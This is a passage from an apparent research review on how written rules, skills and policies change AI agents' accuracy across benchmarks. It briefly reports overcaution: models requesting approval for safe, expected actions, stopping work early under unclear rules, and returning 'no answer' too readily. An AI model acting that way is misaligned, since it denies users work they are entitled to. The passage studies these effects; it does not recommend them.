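The result is mainly of historical interest, and the airline tasks were unreliable. According to Princeton's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. If the answer key contradicts the policy, an agent can lose points for following the policy, as may have happened in the customs experiment.

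The successor test, *τ²-Bench* (2025), compared a telecoms company's original policy with a version rewritten as a workflow. The workflow helped slightly under normal conditions, but it lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when they also received the correct plan for each case. Instructions for finding a solution are of little use to an agent that already has it, and here they seem to have hindered the models.

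*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) also compares performance with and without policies. Its agent, CUGA, attempted 26 business tasks three times in each condition. It completed 46.2 per cent of attempts without policies, 71.8 per cent with two policies and 78.2 per cent with five. The scaffold added each policy only when a trigger matched, so the agent did not have to find the right one in a long document.

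CUGA's policies mostly gave the agent facts it had no other way to get. One listed what the system could not do. Without that policy, the agent responded to impossible requests by asking for irrelevant identifiers or calling unrelated tools. With it, the agent declined them, and at least five tasks went from no successes to three out of three. Another policy warned that certain tools returned errors. The policies closely match the agent's observed failures, so the 32-point gain is probably larger than the same policies would produce on new tasks.

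### Where written guidance helps most

The experiments are collected below. Effects are changes in percentage points unless the table states otherwise.

| Experiment | Guidance | Size | Effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SkillsBench | Expert skills for specialised tasks | 87 tasks, 18 configurations, three attempts per condition | +16.6 | In the reanalysis, 30 of 83 tasks significantly better and none significantly worse |
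| Han and colleagues, SWE-Skills-Bench | Public programming skills | 98 skills, 3,920 pairs | +0.3 | No significant effect for 92 skills |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding rules | General rule files | 58 tasks, one run per file | +6.9 to +13.8 | No file significant; second no-rule score 10.3 points higher |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Developers' rule files | 138 tasks, four agents | +2.4 | p = 0.21 |
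| Gloaguen and colleagues | Model-written rule files | 138 and 300 tasks, four agents | −2 and −0.5 | p = 0.37 and 0.87 |
| Khatri | Developers' rule files | 15 and 17 tasks, two agents, three attempts | +2.2 and −2.0 | Could miss a 30-point effect |
| Lulla and colleagues | Developers' rule files | 124 code changes, one agent | Median time down 28.6 per cent | p < 0.05 for time; correctness not measured |
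| *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* | Five business policies | 26 tasks, three runs | +32.0 | Policies closely match observed failures |

The large gains came from guidance that supplied facts or conventions the agent lacked, and general advice did little. The SkillsBench results by field partly fit this pattern. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics, although agents scored similarly in the two fields without them (42.0 and 45.7 per cent). Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model's training covered the field. But the three tasks with undisclosed grading rules all appear to be natural science tasks. If they are among that field's 14 tasks, they account for about half of its gain.

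One skill in SWE-Skills-Bench provides better evidence, because its text and tasks stayed the same while the agents differed. The skill covers Vitest, a testing tool that was not installed at the start. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the tools it needed for four of ten requirements and submitted untested code for the rest. With the skill, it installed them every time, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three configurations already installed the tools for nine or ten of the ten requirements, and the skill had no significant effect on them.

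The six customs rules probably count as general advice, since GPT-5 already seemed to know some of them. On this view, a company's approval limits should be worth writing down for any model, however capable, because they aren't in its training data. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues expect rules that express an organisation's priorities to stay useful as models improve, while advice on how to write code becomes less useful. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, which may need even less general advice.

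Supplying a missing fact does not guarantee that the agent will use it, as the unauthorised dismissal in the handbook test showed.

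## Why can a rule lower accuracy when the model would have satisfied it anyway?

When models are told to do something they already do, such as show their arithmetic step by step, they fail some problems that they had just solved without the instruction. On mathematics, the loss of accuracy seems to be real, though only about half as large as the published scores suggest, and nobody has established its cause.

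### Constraints taken from the model's own answers

The cleanest test comes from Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. It works like this:

1. Give the model a task x, and keep the task only if the answer is correct.
2. Turn features of that answer into explicit constraints C, such as its length, its method or a word it does not contain.
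3. Add the constraints to the task and run the model again.
4. Count how often the model still solves the task.

The resulting measure is

SustainScore = average of J(M(x + C)) over all tasks x with J(M(x)) = 1.

Here M(x) is the model's answer to x, and J is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model scores 100 per cent if adding the constraints does not lower its performance. J covers only the task, so an answer that ignores a constraint can still count as correct.

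Each task gets five constraints, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. Qi and colleagues checked 200 of the constraints by hand and found that 195 fitted the original answer. At that error rate, the original answer would violate at least one constraint in about 12 per cent of tasks.

In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic, so together they have 122. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved this without constraints. Qi and colleagues then asked it to work out each person's number before adding them up, to write at least 18 sentences under clear headings, and to avoid the word "metal". The model correctly found 40, 36 and 46, but gave their sum as 86, which is 40 plus 46, so it seems to have left out Monic's 36. It ended with a section verifying the answer, but there it rechecked only the three numbers and not the sum.

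Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on mathematics, programming and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. These are the scores for six of them, in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
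| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

All of these models are at least a year old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of the 21.

### How much of the loss is noise

SustainScore would usually fall below 100 per cent even if constraints had no effect, because it includes only tasks that the model solved the first time. Suppose a model always solves 700 of 1,000 problems, never solves 100, and solves the other 200 half the time. Its first run solves about 800. A second run under the same conditions solves the same 700, but only 50 of the 100 borderline problems that the first run solved. The SustainScore is 750/800, or 93.8 per cent. Overall accuracy is still 80 per cent, because the second run also solves 50 problems that the first run missed. This is regression to the mean, which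 also produced many of the apparent losses from skills.

Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so rerunning the same prompt would mostly give the same answer. But any change to the prompt can change whether a model solves a borderline problem. A fair test therefore compares the constrained prompt with one that is reworded but has no added constraint. Qi and colleagues did this for six models on mathematics, using a paraphrase as long as the constrained prompt.

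| Model | Longer paraphrase | With constraints | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | −5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | −2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | −4.2 |

Paraphrasing accounts for about half of the total drop, though Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible. On average, the six models lost 5.4 points with the paraphrase and 10.6 with the constraints, so the constraints account for about 5 points. All six models scored lower with the constraints than with the paraphrase. Even the smallest difference was 2.9 points, or about 21 of 733 problems, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

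Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the six. It lost 3.3 points on mathematics, less than the average loss from paraphrasing alone, so that loss may be entirely noise. Multi-hop questions and code had no paraphrase control. Claude answered only 45.1 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly to begin with, and if many of those successes were borderline, much of its 15-point loss there could also be noise.

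Another result suggests that much of the loss comes from changing the prompt at all, regardless of how many constraints are added. The 15 smaller models kept 87.5 to 90.4 per cent of their mathematics solutions with a single constraint, depending on its type, and about 87 per cent with all five. Constraints on method, which most resemble decision rules, were among the least harmful. Across all three fields, the models kept 84.1 per cent of solutions with one of these, compared with 77.2 per cent with a constraint on length.

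### What the failed runs have in common

Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and found two main types of error. In a reasoning error, such as the crab sum, the model reaches the wrong solution. In an output specification error, the solution is essentially right but the answer breaks a requirement of the task, perhaps by omitting a unit.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made an error of the second type when writing a function called `are_intervals_intersecting`. One constraint required the function or variable names to include "close". Gemini renamed the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`, and its logic was correct, but the grader required the original name. The model's first solution may not have already satisfied this constraint. Neither the required name nor the function's four parameters contain "close", so the solution would have needed another variable that did.

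On mathematics, models that answer directly were more prone to reasoning errors, while models that reason at length often had the right solution in the wrong format. A reasoning model's low SustainScore therefore partly reflects formatting errors. But failure to follow the rules doesn't explain the losses. When Qi and colleagues required particular keywords, eight models satisfied more than 94 per cent of the requirements on average but kept only 84 per cent of their solutions.

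To look for an internal cause, Qi and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes as a model produces the next one. At each step they took the smallest set of words holding half of the weight and found what share of that set came from the constraints. They divided this by the constraints' share of the whole text to get a score. If constraints make up 10 per cent of the text and 15 per cent of the heavily weighted words, the score is 1.5. In seven models working on mathematics, failed runs had higher scores than successful runs at most steps, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer.

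Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with reasoning. But a model might instead attend more to the constraints because it has already gone wrong, and the gap is widest late in the answer, when the mistake may be long past. Hard problems could also cause both the failure and the extra attention. Even if the constraints' share of the heavily weighted words stays the same, the score rises as an answer gets longer, because the constraints become a smaller share of the text. Longer failed runs would score higher for that reason alone.

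A causal test would change the attention directly and measure whether accuracy changes. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that raised a small Qwen model's attention to an instruction to answer only in French. The share of fully French samples rose from 31 to 94 per cent, so attention to an instruction can cause a model to follow it. The paper does not show whether the same change makes the content of the answers worse.

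The attention account and Panavas and colleagues' explanation for the failures with long handbooks, where the rules had too little influence, could both be right, although they also seem to conflict. Five constraints directly after a short problem are hard to overlook, but a model may make many tool calls between reading a clause in a 37-page handbook and needing to apply it.

### The Prompting Inversion

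Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported that rules that helped GPT-4o hurt GPT-5, and named the effect the "Prompting Inversion". Khan compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The first gave only the problem, and the second also asked the model to think step by step. The third asked for step-by-step work under strict rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, and mark the final answer.

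| Model and sample | Problem alone | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 problems | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 problems | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 problems | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

On the full set, GPT-5 solved 1,238 problems with the strict rules and the same number with no instructions. It solved 31 more with a plain request to think step by step. If the strict-rules and step-by-step runs are treated as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval for that gap is 0.7 to 4.0 points. The gap is probably not due to chance, although Khan ran each prompt only once.

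The grading may even have made the strict rules look better than they were. Khan's program looked for a marked final answer and, if it found none, took the last number in the response. Only the strict rules required the marker, so the program was more likely to misread answers to the other two prompts.

The supposed benefit for GPT-4o is much less certain because it is only four problems out of 100. Even if the rules corrected four answers and spoiled none, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Khan did not run GPT-4o on the full set. Without a clear gain on GPT-4o, we can conclude that these rules were worse than a simpler prompt for GPT-5, but not that their effect reversed between the two models.

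Khan attributes GPT-5's errors to excessive literalism. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. The expected age for Ben's phone is two years, but under the strict rules GPT-5 added two to one and got three. In another, it took 25 per cent off a $40 shirt but did not take a further 10 per cent off, because the problem gave no number for "the sale price". These examples are suggestive, but the strict rules produced only three errors in the 100-problem sample. Khan's record is also inconsistent. It gives GPT-5's final answer to the phone problem as 12, although the quoted reasoning arrives at 15, and it lists a model identifier dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

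The ban on common sense differs from the constraints in SustainScore because a model would not have satisfied it without being told to. A model needs ordinary knowledge of language to see what "the sale price" refers to, so the rule was too broad for the task. The ban is also a counterexample to the idea from the coding experiments that prohibitions are the safer kind of rule.

### Evidence from newer models

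No published study seems to have repeated Khan's comparison on the leading models of late 2026, and related experiments have produced conflicting results on whether better models gain less from structure.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three model families on 218 Python functions. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and sometimes made GPT-4o worse, but the newer Qwen model still gained substantially. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern to Khan's: on a planning task, structured reasoning prompts improved GPT-5-Thinking but made Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini worse.

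Khan used one wording per prompt, and the wording of the comparison prompt can also create or hide such patterns. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much models gain from a request to reason step by step. Many models reason even when told to give only the answer. Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points when compared with its answers to that instruction, but 16.0 points when compared with answers cut off after a few words. On GSM8K, rewording the one sentence that asked for the final answer changed which model gained more in 13 per cent of model pairs.

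Developers have published few details of their own experience, but Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This suggests that most of the text had become unnecessary, but not that it was harmful.

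OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of internal coding runs, a range the company calls "directional". The document's advice on shortening prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the gain can't be attributed to removing rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* offers the explanation that detailed procedures written for older models can add noise or narrow the search for a solution, but it gives no experimental evidence for this.

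### Four candidate mechanisms

The explanations for these losses make different predictions, so experiments could separate them. More than one may be right.

| Mechanism | Prediction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule draws attention away from the task | Reducing attention to the rule restores accuracy, with the prompt unchanged | Correlation only |
| The rule disrupts a habit that already works | Solving the task first and applying the rule afterwards removes most of the loss | Tested for bans on words and punctuation, not for decision rules |
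| The model applies a prominent rule where it does not belong | Errors cluster outside the rule's proper scope and lean in the rule's direction | Many examples, few controlled comparisons |
| The model has general principles without the notes that decide cases | Losses fall on cases that a note decides, and supplying the note removes them | Conjecture |

The correlation is the only evidence for the attention account. Qi and colleagues told models to prioritise the correct solution over the constraints, but the six models in the paraphrase comparison averaged 89.9 per cent with that instruction and 89.4 without it. This is only weak evidence against the account, because telling a model what to prioritise may not change its attention.

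The explanation with the best experimental support is that rules disrupt a model's habits, although the evidence comes from a different sort of rule. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models to explain or advise on something without using commas, the word "the" or some other common element. The answers became 14 to 48 per cent less comprehensive in side-by-side ratings. In a sample from three of the models, the restricted answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones.

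The models could write full answers within these limits. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote freely and then rewrote its answer without the banned element, the answer kept 96 per cent of its original length, but only 49 per cent when the ban applied from the start. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 59 and 13 per cent. Versions of the models from before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that this training ties a model's competence to a few familiar templates, and that banning one element makes the model plan a shorter answer.

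The experiment used mostly small models and measured completeness rather than whether a decision was right. A comma ban also forces a model to change how it writes, whereas the constraints in SustainScore come from the model's usual answers and should disrupt it less. Qi and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints. It didn't help, and GLM-Z1-32B's score fell from 89.9 to 77.9 per cent. But the models could see the constraints while thinking, so this was not a fair test of solving first and applying the rule afterwards.

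Instructions can also disrupt the order in which a model works. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning method that, when used alone, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on one puzzle to 100 per cent. The method lost much of its effect inside a longer prompt, where other instructions led the model to commit to an answer before reasoning.

Over-application would explain Khan's literal readings, and there are many other examples. In the skills experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied a template so closely that it put its files in the wrong folder. OpenAI warns that repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more sensitive to instructions in skills and rule files, and says unclear or conflicting ones can make it stop work early. Anthropic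 found that its old rule against multi-line comments was wrong for some very complex code.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested prompts for answering questions from supplied documents. Models scored lower with a prompt that specified what to return if the evidence was missing, even though the right document was present. The suggested reason is that the instruction makes models return "no answer" too readily. This is still a guess, and testing it would require comparing prompts that differ only in that instruction and counting the unnecessary refusals.

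The last mechanism fits customs work best. Rule 3(b) of the General Rules leads an agent to ask what gives a product its essential character, but a legal note may already have settled the classification, as it did for the medical bracelets. An agent with the principle in its prompt might reason from it and never look up the note. Nobody has tested this, and the HSCodeComp ablation could not, because its agents could look up the notes in both conditions.

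*FDE-Gym* (2026) shows how much specific rules can matter when a model has no other source for them. Its agents build systems for a client, and withholding the task's constraints lowered the scores of three leading models by 0.28 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.39). The best score with every rule supplied was 0.82. A similar experiment in customs classification could give the same agent the General Rules alone, the relevant legal notes alone, both, or neither. If the missing notes are the problem, the General Rules should lower accuracy only when given without the notes, and mainly on products whose classification depends on a note.

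## What happens as the number of rules grows?

If an agent meets each of n rules independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. An agent that meets each rule 98 per cent of the time would meet all of 20 rules about 67 per cent of the time, and all of 50 rules about 36 per cent of the time. To meet all 50 rules 90 per cent of the time, it would have to meet each one 99.8 per cent of the time.

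The same formula makes the handbook scores look less bad. The tasks have 12.7 requirements on average, so Claude Fable 5's strict pass rate of 36.2 per cent implies that it met a typical requirement about 92 per cent of the time (0.362 to the power 1/12.7).

### Do agents miss requirements independently?

The near-miss scores from Panavas and colleagues allow a test of this. If misses are independent, an attempt contains at most one with probability

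pⁿ + n × pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p).

Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort passed 21.9 per cent of attempts, which implies a p of about 0.887. With one miss allowed, the formula predicts a pass rate of about 57 per cent, but the model passed about 46 per cent. The prediction for GPT-5.5 is also about 57 per cent, but it passed about 32 per cent. Failed attempts therefore contained more misses each than independence predicts. Some tasks are probably harder than others throughout, and one wrong action can fail several checks at once.

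This calculation is approximate because it uses the mean number of requirements, although tasks have between 3 and 27. Uneven task sizes can look like clustering. If half the tasks had 6 requirements and half had 19, independent misses would give Claude Opus 4.8 a score of about 50 per cent, close to its actual score. GPT-5.5 would get about 49 per cent, still far above its actual 32 per cent. Because of both clustering and uneven task sizes, the 92 per cent figure for Claude Fable 5 is also probably too high.

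In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured more directly whether failures on different constraints are independent. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as an essay in exactly three paragraphs without the letter "e", and programs checked each constraint. Failures within a response were nearly independent. The average correlation between two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

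Repeated attempts at the same prompt were much less independent. Giving three of the models five attempts instead of one raised their success rate by only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because the models tended to fail the same prompts each time.

Multiplying success rates averaged over different models and rules is a mistake, even if failures are independent. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models met each one about 41 per cent of the time. Multiplying those rates would give a success rate of about 0.08 per cent (0.41⁸) for all eight, but the models met all eight in 5.7 per cent of cases. The average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard constraints. Strong models with easy constraints probably account for most of the complete successes.

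### How many rules models can handle

GPT-5.5 did best in Vasileva's test, and its rate of complete success fell below half only at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. These limits are low partly because the constraints are hard. One requires a sentence that correctly states its own word count, and even when given only one constraint, the models met it just 71 per cent of the time. Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens also moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second.

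Models can handle far more rules when each is simple. IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68 per cent of the words when there were 500, according to the review of earlier work in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026). Reasoning models such as o3 were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o fell steeply from the start.

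A report with 68 per cent of its required words would fail any check that requires all of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and their place in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that by the time there were 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, whatever the format. Published results on these tests do not seem to cover the leading models of late 2026.

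### Measuring capacity with nonsense text

The number of rules is a poor measure of how demanding a prompt is when some rules are harder than others, so Kutomanov designed a test in which all the rules are equally simple. The model receives a text of random one-syllable nouns and a list of replacements such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the text while replacing every listed word. No two rules apply to the same word, and a program checks the result. Kutomanov varied the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace, and GPT-4o mini answered 2,958 prompts with up to 256 rules and 10,240 words.

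Kutomanov estimates the model's "instruction capacity" at about 37 to 38 rules with 95 per cent of replacements correct, and about 44 to 46 rules with 50 per cent correct. Both estimates assume ideal conditions, with the model at the start of its answer, a short text and few words to replace. If every word needs replacing, they fall to about 18 and 30 rules. In one comparison using the same eight rules, the model made only about half the replacements correctly with eight distinct words, but nearly all of them with 64.

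The name is misleading, because the model would not start to fail at the 38th rule. Kutomanov measures performance in log-odds, a scale on which 13.8 units separate ideal conditions from the 95 per cent level. In the fitted equations, the last rule in a list of 37 loses only about 2.8 units, so the model should still apply it correctly almost every time. The capacity is 37 because Kutomanov adds up the losses for every position in the list and compares the total with the 13.8. It is better to treat the capacity as an index for comparing models than as the number of rules a prompt can safely contain.

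*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) revised the method and extended it to six more models. At most 16 per cent of GPT-4o mini's recorded failures were wrong replacements made while the model still had its place in the text. The rest came from skipped, repeated or missing lines, or from scoring that failed to account for them. The new capacities are based only on words that are still in place, and all use the 50 per cent level.

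| Model | Capacity at the 50% level, in rules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | 32.8–40.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 29.8–39.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 20.9–26.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 15.3–23.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 15.8–18.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 13.4–15.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | 8.0–12.6 |

The revision lowered the estimate of GPT-4o mini's capacity from 44–46 to 36.4. The earlier figure of 37 to 38 isn't comparable with 36.4 because it was for the 95 per cent level. Comparing one model's capacity at 95 per cent with another's at 50 per cent would also hold the first model to a stricter standard.

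Kutomanov dropped the 95 per cent level because some prompts are harder than others, and the size of that variation changes with the number of rules. The variation cancels out at the 50 per cent level, where harder prompts lose as much as easier ones gain, but not at 95 per cent. One capacity, measured in words of output, came out as either 5,071 or 1.9 depending on the number of rules at which Kutomanov calculated the variation. The drawback of the 50 per cent level is that no organisation would accept a procedure followed only half the time. The index is also a poor measure of general ability, since the oldest of the seven models ranks first.

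The revised scoring also detected errors where the model applied a rule to a word that the rule does not cover. The original GPT-4o mini data contained about 33,000 of these errors and about 29,000 wrong replacements. A model can evidently over-apply rules even when the text has no meaning to misread.

### More requirements, longer text and more conflicts

A longer rulebook has more requirements, more text and more pairs of rules that can conflict. Tests built from real instructions usually mix these effects. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions, but we can't tell from that figure whether the problem was their length or the number of constraints.

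*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) isolated the effect of the number of requirements better by keeping the writing task the same and adding one to ten compatible instructions. GPT-4o met a single instruction 94 per cent of the time. With ten, it met each one 85 per cent of the time and all ten in 21 per cent of cases. That 21 per cent is close to what compounding the 85 per cent rate predicts, since 0.85¹⁰ is about 20 per cent. Compounding the single-instruction rate of 94 per cent would have predicted 54 per cent. Across six models given ten instructions, predictions from single-instruction rates were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 2 points for predictions from rates measured with all ten present.

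An organisation that tests its rules one at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model follows the full set. Grading with a language model can hide the problem. GPT-4o passed 66 per cent of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while Harada and colleagues' checking programs passed 21 per cent.

The length of the text also affects accuracy, separately from the number of rules. In the original GPT-4o mini data, doubling the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third, while doubling the length of a text already longer than about 270 words cut them by about four-fifths. Much of the length effect must come from the model losing its place while copying, which matters less in office work. But even among words still in place, longer texts made replacements less accurate in six of Kutomanov's seven models, and more rules did so in five.

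Kutomanov cites two older results from situations closer to an agent's. In an experiment by Gamage, Mistral Large 3 followed 73 per cent of the prohibitions in its system prompt at the fifth turn of a dialogue and 33 per cent at the sixteenth, although it kept performing every required action. In a test of long dialogues about images, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points. Both results support the idea that a rule has less influence the further back it is in the input, for which the handbook test gave only indirect evidence.

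The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four rules make 6 pairs, 12 make 66 and 50 make 1,225. When Vasileva drew constraints at random, a program rejected about 32 per cent of the sets of four as impossible to satisfy, and about 98 per cent of the sets of 12. A 6 per cent chance of conflict in each pair would produce roughly these figures. Experts writing a procedure will avoid most outright contradictions, so conflicts should be much rarer in a real handbook.

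Vasileva also deliberately gave the models some sets of rules that were impossible to follow in full. When a required word contained a banned letter, the models included the word 73 per cent of the time and never obeyed the ban. If a procedure doesn't say which of two rules has priority, the model's own preference may determine which one it follows.

Rules can interfere with each other even when they are compatible. In Harada and colleagues' programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97 per cent of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2 per cent when there were five others. The drop may be due to long lines in the software licence notice that one of the other rules required.

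### Why 50 coding rules did no visible harm

*Guardrails Beat Guidance*, the study of programmers' rule files, found no decline in solved tasks with up to 50 rules. This is consistent with the other results because the hidden tests checked only whether the code worked, not whether the agent had followed the rules. Harada and colleagues measured both. When they increased the number of style rules from one to six, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, but the share that both worked and followed every rule fell sharply. An agent given 50 rules may likewise fix the bug but break several of the rules. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* was also too small to rule out a moderate decline in solved tasks.

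Extra requirements sometimes lower performance on the task itself. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Mittal in which a formatting requirement cut one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 93 to 27 per cent. The task and the rules are also separate only in work like bug fixing, where code can run correctly and still violate the style guide. A customs code is correct only if it follows from the rules, so an error in applying them can make it wrong.

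## Does more reasoning make agents better at applying rules?

Extra reasoning seems to help most when a model already has the facts and rules but must work out how they combine. On one test of this kind, higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's score from about 18 to 33 per cent. In customs classification, where the agent must look up much of the answer, longer reasoning was associated with lower scores. On tests with long handbooks, the effect was too small to measure for most individual models.

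### Reasoning before searching the tariff

Yang and colleagues noticed that WebSailor did worse than SmolAgent on HSCodeComp, although both ran GPT-5 with the same tools. WebSailor's prompt encouraged long reasoning before each tool call, so they wrote two variants that encouraged less reasoning. WebSailor scored 40.82 per cent (258 of 632 products) when it went straight to its tools, 37.34 per cent (236) with a moderate amount of reasoning, and 35.44 per cent (224) with the original prompt.

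If the runs are independent samples, the 95 per cent interval for the full 5.4-point drop runs from almost zero to 10.7 points. That is slightly stronger evidence than the experiment with the six rules produced, but neither of the two smaller steps would be significant alone.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to WebSailor committing to a code before it searches. For a men's polyester T-shirt, it recalled 6109.90.1050, which is for women's shirts, as the men's code and searched for confirmation. SmolAgent searched for the men's suffix instead and found 6109.90.1007. For a paint spray gun, WebSailor reasoned its way to 8424.20.1000 and answered without searching, but that code covers simple piston pumps and powder bellows.

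In both examples, WebSailor chose the correct heading and subheading (the first six digits) but got the national digits wrong. Those digits can't be derived by reasoning from the General Rules. The overall scores show the same pattern. With its original prompt, WebSailor was almost level with SmolAgent at four digits (70.56 against 70.89 per cent, both without images), but it was 2.5 points behind at six digits, 5.1 at eight and 7.3 at ten.

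The experiment is therefore better evidence about guessing facts than about applying rules. The default set-up also left out the six decision rules, and Yang and colleagues varied the prompt, not GPT-5's effort setting. Raising that setting on newer models may have the opposite effect on searching. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that at higher effort, agents can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on deriving conclusions and a larger share on retrieving, interpreting and verifying information. WebSailor's problem may have been that it produced a full answer before its first search.

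Committing early to a heading is not always a mistake. Yang and colleagues criticise an agent for starting its search for an imitation-leather camera half case under heading 42.02, whereas the answer key gives a residual code for plastics. Heading 42.02 names camera cases, so it was a reasonable place to start. The key may still be right, because a half case covers only part of the camera.

### Reflection and voting

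Two other ways of using more computation on HSCodeComp also failed to improve results meaningfully. When Yang and colleagues had SmolAgent evaluate and revise its own reasoning and actions, its score went from 42.72 to 42.57 per cent, a difference of about one product. Taking the most common answer from up to 16 separate runs helped negligibly.

Voting can only amplify a tendency the agent already has. Suppose the agent gets a product right in 70 per cent of runs, and all its wrong runs give the same code. A majority of 16 runs will then be right about 93 per cent of the time. If the agent is right in only 30 per cent of runs, that falls to about 3 per cent. When voting leaves overall accuracy about the same, either these gains and losses roughly cancelled out or the runs mostly agreed to begin with.

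The answer key also limits how much voting can raise the score. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer disagreed with the key on some products. More votes for a better-supported code would not raise the score on those products, because that code doesn't match the key.

### Effort settings and long handbooks

Panavas and colleagues ran ten models on HANDBOOK.md at two reasoning settings each, usually the developer's default and a higher one. The last column is the standard error of the change, calculated as if all 260 attempts per setting were independent.

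| Model | Default | Higher effort | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2% | 36.2% | +2.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 23.5% | +2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 21.9% | +3.0 | 3.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% | 10.0% | −2.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 11.2% | +2.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 10.4% | +2.7 | 2.5 |
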